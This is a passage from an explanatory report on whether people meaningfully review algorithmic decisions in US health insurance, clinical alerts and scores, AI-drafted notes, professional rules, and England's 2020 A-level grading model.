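Judge John Tunheim held that federal law blocked several of the patients' claims, but let them pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's coverage documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. As in the Cigna case, the patients can continue mainly because the insurer promised them human judgement in writing. An insurer could respond by having its doctors review claims more thoroughly or by removing the promise from future coverage documents.

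UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, calling this a "faulty premise". *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on 9 March, leaves that dispute for later but lists the evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. This includes documents on whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, records of its internal AI Review Board, and material on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules. That limit is reasonable for a claim about human review, because the code could explain how the tool arrived at 16.6 days but not whether a doctor felt free to allow more.

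The order also cites a Senate investigation from October 2024. According to the court, the investigation confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is relevant evidence, but it does not show that the tool caused the additional denials or that they were wrong. UnitedHealth may have changed other policies at the same time, and the court has not ruled on the cause.

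The patients also want compensation for the premiums they paid. They argue that UnitedHealth sold them insurance in which physicians would make the decisions, and that insurance in which software makes them is worth less. If the court accepts this, even customers who never had a claim refused could have lost money because the review was a formality. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents customers from challenging prices that a regulator has approved. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, objects that the company raised this defence far too late.

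Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

### Rules about who signs and rules about how

A law can require a particular kind of person to make the decision, or it can regulate what that person must do first. The older California provision explicitly covers only who decides, and Judge Drozd had to interpret it to cover what that person must do before deciding. Newer rules are more explicit about the review itself.

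| Rule | Who must decide | What the review must involve |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1367.01(e) | A licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional | The clause does not say |
| Medicare Advantage rules, for coverage since January 2024 | A physician or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the plan issues it | The patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes, as well as Medicare's coverage criteria |
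| California SB 1120, since January 2025 | The same professionals as in section 1367.01(e); software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and her individual circumstances |
| Arizona HB 2175, since July 2026 | A medical director | An individual review with independent medical judgement, without relying solely on recommendations from any other source |

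The Medicare Advantage rule requires a qualified reviewer, and its clause on individual circumstances prevents a plan from deciding on a forecast alone. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, explained in February 2024 that a plan may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but may not end care because of that prediction alone. A medical director who cited only a predicted stay of 16.6 days would break the rule. One who also cited a note that the patient could walk to the bathroom might comply, even if she had based her decision on the forecast and looked for the note afterwards.

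SB 1120 also covers both, and adds requirements for the software. A tool used in utilisation review must take account of the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and may not base its determination solely on a group dataset. It may not replace a health care provider's decisions. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and keep it open to state inspection. The law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its system is not an algorithm. The law also covers retrospective review, the stage at which PxDx operated.

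SB 1120 protects fewer patients than its wording suggests. Federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so the law would not generally protect patients like those whose care naviHealth reviewed. ERISA also prevents states from applying their insurance laws to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. Those workers may have to rely on the plan's wording and on their federal right to have a health professional involved in an appeal.

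Arizona's law is the clearest about what the doctor must do. She must review each denial "individually", which rules out signing 50 at once, and use independent judgement, which requires more than checking that the software applied its list correctly. She also may not rely solely on another source's recommendation, whether it comes from a nurse, an outside contractor or software, so the rule applies whether or not a tool counts as AI. But "solely" raises the same problem as in Article 22. If a medical director glances at one line of the record before agreeing with a proposed denial, the insurer can say that she relied on the record too.

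None of these provisions sets a maximum caseload or a minimum review time, or prohibits a target like naviHealth's. An insurer could train its doctors, give them access to every file and still assign them so many cases that they open few of the files. The provisions also do not protect a reviewer who departs from the software's proposal, whereas the EU's Platform Work Directive forbids platforms to penalise oversight staff for overriding automated decisions. The American rules deal better with the failure at Cigna than with the one at naviHealth, because a regulator can detect batch signing from the time stamps, but pressure on staff may appear only in their appraisals.

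### WISeR: prior authorisation in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, has required prior authorisation for few services. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI and other technology to review requests for selected services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. If providers do not request authorisation in advance, their claims are reviewed before Medicare pays.

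CMS defends the pilot as a way to protect patients from needless procedures and taxpayers from paying for them. It says that software may speed up the process, but that only licensed clinicians may decide that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage requirements. A provider can resubmit a refused request with more evidence. As at Cigna, software can clear a request, and a clinician has to be involved only in a refusal. The important difference is that the provider submits medical documentation with the request, so the clinician has more to read than two codes.

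Critics' main objection is that CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent. CMS adjusts the payment for the quality of their work, including the experience of providers and patients. This weakens the incentive to refuse too much but does not remove it, because a company still has to refuse some requests to produce savings. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this is a concern about the reviewers' intentions, since an employer that profits from refusals can influence how its clinicians see their job.

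Approval rates for such a programme do not show how often clinicians overrule the software. If the software proposes to refuse 300 of 1,000 requests and clinicians sign every refusal, the approval rate is 70 per cent. The rate is the same if the software proposes to refuse 400 and clinicians approve 100 of those after reading the files. To distinguish the two cases, CMS would have to publish how often clinicians disagreed with proposed refusals, and even that would not show whether they disagreed in the right cases.

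### Whether a medical board can discipline the signer

A doctor who signs a denial is using a professional licence, so a state medical board might discipline her for refusing care without examining the case. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), Arizona's Court of Appeals held that deciding whether surgery was medically necessary was a medical decision, and that the state board could review it. The court rejected an argument insurers' doctors have made, that they make insurance decisions and do not practise medicine. John Murphy, medical director of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona, had declined to approve gallbladder surgery that the patient's surgeon recommended. The surgeon operated anyway and complained to the board, which sent Murphy a letter of concern.

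The case shows that a medical board has the power to act, but not that boards regularly use it. In Arizona a letter of concern is a warning and does not count as discipline. ProPublica reports no action by a medical board against Dopke or the two colleagues whose totals it published, and in Maryland it was the insurance regulator that responded to its questions about PxDx. Boards mostly act on complaints about individual patients' cases, and a patient with a $350 bill is more likely to appeal or pay than to report a doctor she has never met. The doctor may also be licensed in another state. A board that did investigate could ask the doctor what she had considered in a particular case, a question that is harder to answer by describing the company's procedure.

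## Nurses and doctors working with alerts, scores and drafted notes

Unlike Cigna's medical directors, a nurse on a ward can look at the patient. She can see the colour of his skin, ask how he feels and notice that he is harder to wake than he was that morning. But those observations protect him only if they can change what happens next. That depends on the hospital's protocols, the number of alerts she has to answer, and who takes the blame if she is wrong.

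### The sepsis alert at UC Davis

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The Wall Street Journal reported her case on 15 June 2023, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises it. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because the software had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. Her objection was plausible, since leukaemia can distort the white blood cell count, one of the usual signs of sepsis. Although a blood test could expose him to infection and add to his costs, she drew his blood anyway, and the test was negative.

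Beebe and the hospital describe her position differently.

| | Beebe's account | UC Davis's account |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test after an alert | Required by protocol | Recommended |
| Who can decide against it | A physician has to approve | The nurse should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician |
| Risk to a nurse who overrides | Possible discipline if she is wrong | None, unless the override is "blatantly against standards of care" |

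In both accounts, a nurse who disagrees with an alert has to involve a physician. The written protocol could show whether the test was compulsory, but a nurse who believes that a wrong override could lead to discipline has little reason to override the alert, even if the hospital would not punish her.

Drawing the blood may still have been the right decision, even though the test was negative. Leukaemia and its treatment weaken the immune system, so these patients are at particular risk of sepsis, and delayed treatment can kill them. A hospital could reasonably prefer to test several patients who don't have sepsis rather than trust one confident nurse and miss a case.

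That defence is much weaker when the protocol calls for something more dangerous than a blood test. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where an alert flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse helping in the emergency department, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

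This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment. If it is accurate, the override worked because a nurse was willing to defy an instruction and a doctor happened to be close enough to hear. A safer protocol would allow the blood test on the alert alone but hold the fluids until somebody had examined the patient.

National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses about such conflicts. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 24 per cent said that AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17 per cent could override the output, 34 per cent needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31 per cent were not allowed to override it. The union campaigns for a right to override, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the survey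 cannot show how common the problem is. But it suggests that Beebe was not alone in believing she needed permission.

### How many alerts a ward can check

In the best-known test of a sepsis alert, Wong and colleagues (2021) applied a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model produced alerts in 6,971 of them. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis and missed the other 1,709, or 67 per cent. About 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight of them to find one case.

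If a nurse took ten minutes to assess each of the other 6,128 flagged patients, the false alerts would take more than 1,000 hours. The model also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and nurses who spend their time on flagged patients have less for the patients it didn't flag. Epic has since released a second version that it claims performs better, and it says that studies in clinical settings found improved outcomes with its model.

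Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy required bedside staff to assess every one. He had earlier told the magazine of the union National Nurses United (2024) that he could spend close to an hour following up false alerts, because he had to call the attending physician and both of them then wrote a report. Mitchell was estimating, and Kaiser says that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors its systems, but his description shows that nurses have to spend time documenting false alerts even when they can see at once that the patient is well.

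Hospitals can also reject a tool entirely. In 2023 UC Davis began a pilot of BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe found its alerts vague because they reported changes in vital signs without indicating what might be wrong. After about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. That decision helped the nurses who had been responding to the alerts more than permission to override them one at a time.

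Other alerts have done better, including CONCERN, a model built at Columbia University that uses nurses' behaviour as a sign of trouble, for example when they check a patient more often than the routine requires. In a trial of more than 60,000 hospital stays, published by Rossetti and colleagues in 2025, patients on wards with the system had a 36 per cent lower risk of death than patients on other wards. They were also more likely to be moved to intensive care unexpectedly, perhaps because staff acted sooner. Most alerts rely on test results and vital signs, which don't show that a patient's skin feels wrong. CONCERN makes some use of what nurses notice at the bedside, even when they haven't put it into words.

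### NarxCare: a score in place of a history

Many American states require doctors to check a prescription database before prescribing opioids. The database lists the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed in each person's name. Bamboo Health's NarxCare turns these records into scores from 000 to 999 for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, and adds a separate score for overdose risk. The scores depend on factors such as doses, overlapping prescriptions, and how many prescribers and pharmacies a patient has used.

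Maia Szalavitz reported in Wired in 2021 on a woman with severe pain from endometriosis, whom she called Kathryn. A hospital stopped giving Kathryn opioids and sent her home, and her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient, citing her NarxCare score. Kathryn eventually found a likely explanation. Vets had prescribed opioids and sedatives for her two sick dogs, and pharmacies record such prescriptions under the owner's name, so in the data she looked like someone collecting drugs from many doctors.

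The NarxCare score does not reflect why each prescription was written. A person with cancer whose surgeon, oncologist and family doctor all prescribe painkillers can look much like a person who visits three doctors to obtain more pills. A doctor could check the score quickly, because NarxCare also displays the underlying prescriptions. If the list showed that several prescribers were vets, for example, the doctor could telephone one of them.

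Asking the patient may not be enough when an opioid score is high. Unlike the sepsis alert for Beebe's patient, a high opioid score makes the patient less believable, because it suggests that they may be lying to get drugs. "They were for my dogs" then sounds like an excuse. The doctor needs to check the explanation against something else, because the patient is the person best able to correct the score but may not be believed.

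The doctor can disregard the score without anyone's permission, and the company says it should not be the sole basis for a decision. But she is under pressure to follow it, because if she prescribes to a high-scoring patient who then overdoses, she may have to explain herself to a medical board or a prosecutor. A patient she refuses may suffer badly, but probably nobody will investigate. The records behind the score are still useful because opioids and sedatives are dangerous together and some patients conceal what they take.

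### Signing what software has drafted

Ambient scribes are programs that record a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. Other programs draft replies to patients' messages. A doctor who checks a draft note has an advantage over other reviewers because she was in the room. But the recording captures only what somebody said. If she saw the patient wince as he sat down and did not mention it aloud, the draft will omit it. The draft may also describe an examination that never took place.

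A doctor can see an addition in a drafted note, but a note with an omission still reads smoothly and has no obvious gap. To find an omission, she has to recall the consultation before she reads the draft, or replay the recording. Recalling it is feasible a minute after the patient leaves, but in the evening, after twenty patients, she may remember the draft better than the visit.

Drafted replies to patients' messages pose a different problem, because checking one can take most of the work of writing it. Suppose a patient writes that she has had a dry cough for two weeks, and the program drafts a sympathetic reply recommending rest and fluids. Her record shows that she recently started an ACE inhibitor, a blood-pressure drug that often causes a cough. The doctor will catch this only by opening the medication list and thinking about it.

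Hospitals buy these tools mainly to save time. Scientific American reports that studies of ambient scribes found savings ranging from negligible to 22 minutes a day. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked what return a hospital gets from saving six minutes. In a randomised trial of two scribes by Lukac and colleagues (2025), with 238 physicians at UCLA, one scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by about a tenth compared with a control group, and the other made no clear difference.

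For a doctor with twenty patients a day, saving six minutes works out to 18 seconds per note. If she spent another 30 seconds checking each draft against her memory, her notes would take four minutes longer in total than they did without the drafts. A hospital that reports a large time saving should therefore also report how much its doctors change the drafts. A small saving may mean that they read the drafts properly.

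At UC San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with access to drafted replies spent 22 per cent longer reading messages, spent no less time replying, and wrote replies that were 18 per cent longer. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians used the drafts for only about 20 per cent of replies, though they reported feeling less burdened. Both studies tested early models, and newer drafts may need fewer changes. As with the override rate, a low rate of editing could mean either that the drafts are good or that clinicians read them carelessly. Controlled studies with planted errors are a better way to find out which.

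California law gives hospitals a reason to claim that doctors read the drafts. Since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human (California Assembly Committee on Health, *AB 2575 (Ortega)*, 2026). They can omit the disclaimer if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. If a doctor only glances at a draft before clicking "send", the patient may not be told that software wrote it, much as a nominal reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22.

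### What the professions require of the person who signs

The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors in the United Kingdom, states in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* that doctors are responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, and that the usual professional standards apply. They must work within their competence, discuss uncertainties with patients, and report incidents in which software endangers someone. The GMC also expects the people who create, test and update a tool, including employers, to remain responsible for those tasks once it is in use. But it regulates individual practitioners, not hospitals or software, so it has little power to enforce that expectation against a company.

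The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license American doctors, gives more detailed guidance in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The guidance is not binding, but the boards can draw on it in disciplinary cases. It holds the physician ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to give her reasons. If she has none, she may have fallen below the standard of care even if the patient does well. This rule against rubber-stamping is as clear as any from the data protection authorities, because it applies to correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

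The FSMB asks more of a doctor who disagrees with an algorithm than of one who agrees. She should document her reasons and be prepared to defend them if the patient is harmed. Written reasons help a later investigator, but they make an override take even longer. A board that wanted equal care in both cases could ask for a sentence of reasoning whether the doctor agrees or disagrees. The FSMB also says that when nobody can explain how an algorithm works, the doctor should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output. It is hard to see how Beebe could have done this, since she said of the alert, "I can't know why."

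Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, allows a practitioner to use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if she reviews all records created with it, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. She must also tell patients that she uses it. Because the duty to review is attached to diagnostic use, it is less clear that the law covers an AI scribe that only writes up what was said. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) applies to any output but is less strict. It says doctors should check accuracy before using an output or adding it to a record "as far as is reasonably practicable". A doctor with many drafts to sign could argue that this wording allows her to check very little.

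Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy limits what the software may do. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative tasks and, with conditions, for supporting work such as preparing notes. AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, and a therapist must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, which the governor vetoed in September 2026 as too broad. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports opponents' argument that the bill would have made clinicians constantly review and sign off on AI activity, even when it was routine. The objection has some merit, since a therapist who has to approve every trivial output may start approving important ones just as routinely. Illinois's outright bans avoid this problem for the uses they cover, because there is no output to approve.

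These rules have produced few cases so far. Patient Safety Learning (2026) reports that the UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council received its first four AI-related referrals in 2025 and one more in early 2026. One of them led to a full investigation. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, finds in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that guidance for professionals who use AI is still limited and covers only a few disciplines.

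### The FDA's test: can the clinician check the basis?

American device law instead addresses whether the software gives a clinician enough information to check it. Since December 2016, federal law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. The software must meet four criteria: it does not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns; it works with medical information; it supports a health professional's decisions; and it is intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

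A program that recommends an antibiotic and shows the laboratory result, the patient's allergies and the guideline it applied could meet this criterion, but one that displays only "sepsis risk: high" would not. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed a tool that identifies possible opioid addiction from prescription patterns and other patient data as an example of a device.

The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. According to the National Law Review, the agency will now consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can independently review the basis for the software's recommendation. This is a sensible addition, because an explanation is of little use to someone with no time to read it. It also means alerts for emergencies such as sepsis are still likely to count as devices.

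A product that fails the criterion can still be sold lawfully if its manufacturer satisfies the FDA's rules for devices, which may require evidence that the product is safe and effective. A hospital may therefore buy an alert that its nurses cannot check.

Meeting the criterion does not guarantee a real review either. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, and the FDA does not inspect how many patients a nurse has or what her protocol allows. A better alert might have shown Beebe that the white cell count had triggered it. She could then have told the physician exactly why the alert was wrong, but by her account she would still have needed his approval.

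### Whether employers must provide time and authority

California came closest to imposing such a duty in 2026, with two bills that the California Nurses Association sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, AB 1979, on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional can still exercise independent judgement when an AI system informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to perform clinical functions that require a licence. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), the medical boards can act against physicians who break the law, and licensing boards can seek an injunction where a violation amounts to unlicensed practice.

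The wording became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. The April version, which the Medical Board of California summarised in May, would have required employers to ensure that no clinical decision was based solely on a system's output and that a professional actually exercised independent judgement in approving it. By July, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), employers only had to take reasonable steps to preserve the professional's ability to exercise that judgement. A hospital can comply with the later version even if its doctors approve every output, provided they were free not to. One justification for the change is that a hospital can control a protocol more easily than a doctor's attention. A protocol that forbade nurses to question a sepsis alert would still be hard to reconcile with the law.

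AB 1979 does not mention time. The other bill, AB 2575, did, but only narrowly. The March version would have required employers to give clinicians information about a tool and "ample time" to read it and decide whether and how to use the tool. It would also have forbidden employers to retaliate against a worker for overriding an output, or for following one from a tool that the employer had approved. Newsom vetoed the bill. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that he found its "solely based on" standard of evidence impractical and thought the labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

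The second reason raises a real difficulty. Whether a hospital punished Hart for refusing to give fluids or for endangering a patient depends on whether the refusal was medically sound, and an official who handles wage claims is poorly equipped to judge that. The legislature could give the question to a panel of clinicians. In October 2025, Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act*, which would protect professionals who override AI outputs, but it is not law.

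Some existing rules indirectly give clinicians time for review. California limits how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse, normally five on a general medical or surgical ward. This leaves nurses some time to examine a flagged patient, but the limit does not depend on how many alerts their patients generate. None of the professional rules described here specifies how many alerts or drafts one clinician can properly review.

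### Who absorbs the blame

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names what can happen to a person in Beebe's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technological system and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a command to close a valve, whether or not the valve closed. The valve had stuck open, but the operators relied on the light, and early accounts put much of the blame on them.

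Wagner warns about liability without control, and Elish adds an account of who benefits from this arrangement. Her main cases come from nuclear power and aviation, where disasters prompt long public inquiries. But a death caused by a wrong sepsis alert may look like an ordinary death from a serious illness, and perhaps nobody will be blamed.

Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to medicine and warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks" for AI. A hospital has a doctor make the final decision on an AI recommendation that she cannot fully check. If the patient is harmed, a court considering negligence looks first at her conduct. A claim against the developer is harder, partly because the developer can point to the doctor who was supposed to catch the error. The cost of a faulty product ends up with her or her employer. Contracts can also shift that cost to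 them, and Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, advises them to be cautious about agreeing to cover an AI supplier against claims.

An NHS hospital normally pays damages for its staff's negligence, so an employed doctor mainly risks her licence and reputation. Fear of blame is still widespread. *AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026) reports research by MDDUS, another indemnity organisation, in which doctors feared that poorly implemented tools would leave them responsible for errors in AI-generated outputs. This fear can also push a clinician towards accepting the output, because she can say she followed the protocol if an alert turns out to be wrong, whereas overriding a correct alert would be her decision alone.

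The counterargument is that patients are safer when one person answers for their care. Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, argues that people can trust a clinician they barely know because they can ask for her reasons and know that she will answer for the outcome. If responsibility is spread across developers, hospitals and regulators, nobody may be clearly in charge. The California Hospital Association made a more practical version of this argument against AB 2575 when its spokesman told Capitol Weekly, in *AB 2575 Rage Against the Machine*, that the bill would shield a clinician whose override harmed a patient from remedial action. The bill's author, Assemblymember Ortega, answered that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

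The reply is convincing about responsibility to the patient. Hart refused the fluids because he regarded the woman's lungs as his concern, whatever the screen showed, and a nurse who could pass all responsibility to the software would have less reason to look for a catheter. But one person can answer to the patient without bearing all the consequences of a mistake. Courts often hold several parties liable for the same injury, and a hospital that bought an inaccurate alert and required nurses to obey it can be at fault alongside the nurse who obeyed. Beger wants accountability built into several layers of the system, as long as somebody always answers for the decision.

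AB 2575 contained a clause along these lines. It would have barred anyone who developed, selected or deployed an AI system from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause, which would end their own liability. They could still have argued that the clinician was partly at fault. The governor vetoed the bill, reportedly because of objections about evidence and the labour commissioner's expertise, not this clause.

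## Teachers, grades and automated marking

A teacher who has taught a pupil for two years knows far more about her than a recruiter knows about an applicant. England relied on that knowledge in 2020, when the government cancelled summer exams because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated and ranked their pupils' performance, and exam boards then used a statistical model to set most A-level grades. Pupils usually take A-levels at 18, and universities use the results to select students, so a pupil could lose her place because of a lower grade. Ofqual, the exam regulator, maintained that there had been enough human involvement to satisfy data protection law. The government dropped the model within days, but the role of the teacher or examiner is still in question because software now marks some school tests and flags work that AI may have written.

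### How the model set a grade

Ofqual asked schools to judge the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in the exam for each subject, and to rank the pupils in order. The exam boards entered these grades and rankings into a model. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the model step by step. Except in small classes, the teachers' grades only helped to rank the pupils.

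Suppose 20 pupils take history at a school where 60 pupils took it over the previous three years. Three of the 60 got an A and none got an A*, the top grade. The model starts from these past results and adjusts them for how well this year's pupils did in their GCSEs, the exams they took at 16. For each grade, it calculates:

*predicted share = past share + match rate × (share expected from this year's GCSEs − share expected from earlier pupils' GCSEs)*

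The expected shares come from national figures on how pupils with similar GCSE results later did in the subject. The match rate is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results the boards could find, using either this year's pupils or those from past years, whichever gives the lower figure. In this class it is 18 out of 20, or 0.9.

This year's pupils resemble the earlier ones, except for one girl whose GCSEs put her in the top tenth nationally. In Ofqual's illustrative national figures, 36.1 per cent of such pupils got an A*. Her record raises the expected share of A* grades among the 18 pupils with known GCSE results by about 2 percentage points, or 1.8 after adjusting for the match rate.

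| Grade | Earlier pupils with this grade or better | Prediction for this year | Pupils at this grade or better, according to the teacher | Pupils at this grade or better, according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1.8% | 1 | 0 |
| A | 5% | 8.5% | 3 | 2 |
| B | 25% | 28.4% | 8 | 6 |
| C | 60% | 62.0% | 14 | 12 |
| D | 85% | 85.7% | 18 | 17 |
| E | 100% | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The boards then match the school's ranking to these shares. One pupil is 5 per cent of the class, so the predicted share of A*s would have to reach 2.5 per cent to round up to one pupil. The girl therefore gets an A, although her teacher ranked her first and gave her an A*. Her GCSE results earn the class a second A, but it goes to the pupil ranked below her. Seven of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teacher gave them, and nobody gets a higher one.

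Finally, the boards adjusted the grade boundaries so that results across the country matched a national prediction. This could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary, as the girl is, and a favourable adjustment might have given her the A*. Nothing she or her teacher could add about her work would have done that. The model could also fail a pupil because of earlier pupils' results. In Ofqual's worked example, 4 of 89 earlier pupils at a school had failed, so the pupil ranked last in a class of 35 fails too.

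### The lowered grades and the small-class exception

Ofqual had good reasons not to use the teachers' grades as they stood. It calculated that they would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had predicted how their pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, so pupils with cautious teachers would have lost out. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades.

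The model lowered 39.1 per cent of 718,276 A-level grades, or about 281,000. It lowered 35.6 per cent of all grades by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three or more, and raised just over 2 per cent. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 per cent of the final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. This is a generous measure of accuracy, because one grade can decide whether a university admits a pupil.

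Ofqual accepted that no model could reliably predict the grades of a handful of pupils, so it gave the teachers' grades more weight in small classes. The weight depended on an average of the number of pupils in this year's entry and in past entries, weighted towards the smaller number. If the average was below 5, the teacher's grades stood. Between 5 and 15, the boards blended them with the model's prediction, and above 15 they used only the prediction. The history class has an average of 30, so its teacher's grades had no weight. Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm* (2020), an account from the chambers of a barrister who acted against Ofqual, instead describes an exemption for groups of five or fewer. Under the actual rule, a class of five at a school with 15 earlier pupils has an average of 7.5, so the teacher's grades had a weight of three-quarters.

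A teacher's authority therefore depended on how many pupils took her subject. The share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction in Latin, which few pupils take, and 0.4 points higher in mathematics. From 2019, the share at A or above rose by 4.7 points at independent schools, which tend to have smaller classes, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual pointed out that such changes vary between types of school in any year, and its tests before results day had found little sign that the model would widen existing gaps. But those tests mainly measured whether a school's mix of pupils affected the accuracy of the prediction, so they would not reveal an advantage from small classes.

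The boards issued the grades on 13 August 2020. The next day, lawyers for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old pupil, wrote to Ofqual threatening to take it to court. Dickens's *From all Bs to Es* describes another challenge planned by six pupils. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way, and pupils received the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. That restored the A* to pupils like the girl in the history class, but it also left in the optimism in teachers' grades that Ofqual had wanted to remove.

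### Ofqual's claim that people made the decision

Parfitt-Ford's lawyers had argued, among other things, that the model broke the rules on automated decisions. Ofqual had already argued in its privacy impact statement (Ofqual, 2020) that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply, because teachers determined the grades and rankings that went into the process, and responsible officers at the exam boards reviewed the results before signing them off. It added that it profiled the school, not the individual candidate.

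The ranking is the more convincing part of this argument. The girl would have got a B if the history teacher had ranked her third. Unlike someone who merely types in a candidate's data, the teacher had assessed this particular pupil, and the assessment affected her grade. But the decision that mattered to the girl was the grade, and the teacher had ranked her without knowing where the boundaries would fall. The teacher had no way to tell the boards that the three best pupils all deserved an A or better, and could not change the grades once the model had produced them.

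Ofqual also reported that 58.7 per cent of the teachers' grades were unchanged. In larger classes this shows only that the two methods often agreed, because the formula does not use the teacher's grade. The girl would have got the same A if her teacher had given her a B and still ranked her first. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to influence here, as a low override rate is elsewhere.

The exam boards' officers had the authority to refuse to sign off the results. According to Ofqual, they checked the outcomes for each subject, looked at individual schools where appropriate, and investigated anything anomalous. An A for the best pupil at a school with no recent A* would not look anomalous, because the model was built to produce such results. The officers had no exam scripts to read and knew nothing about the girl beyond the school's submission and her GCSE record.

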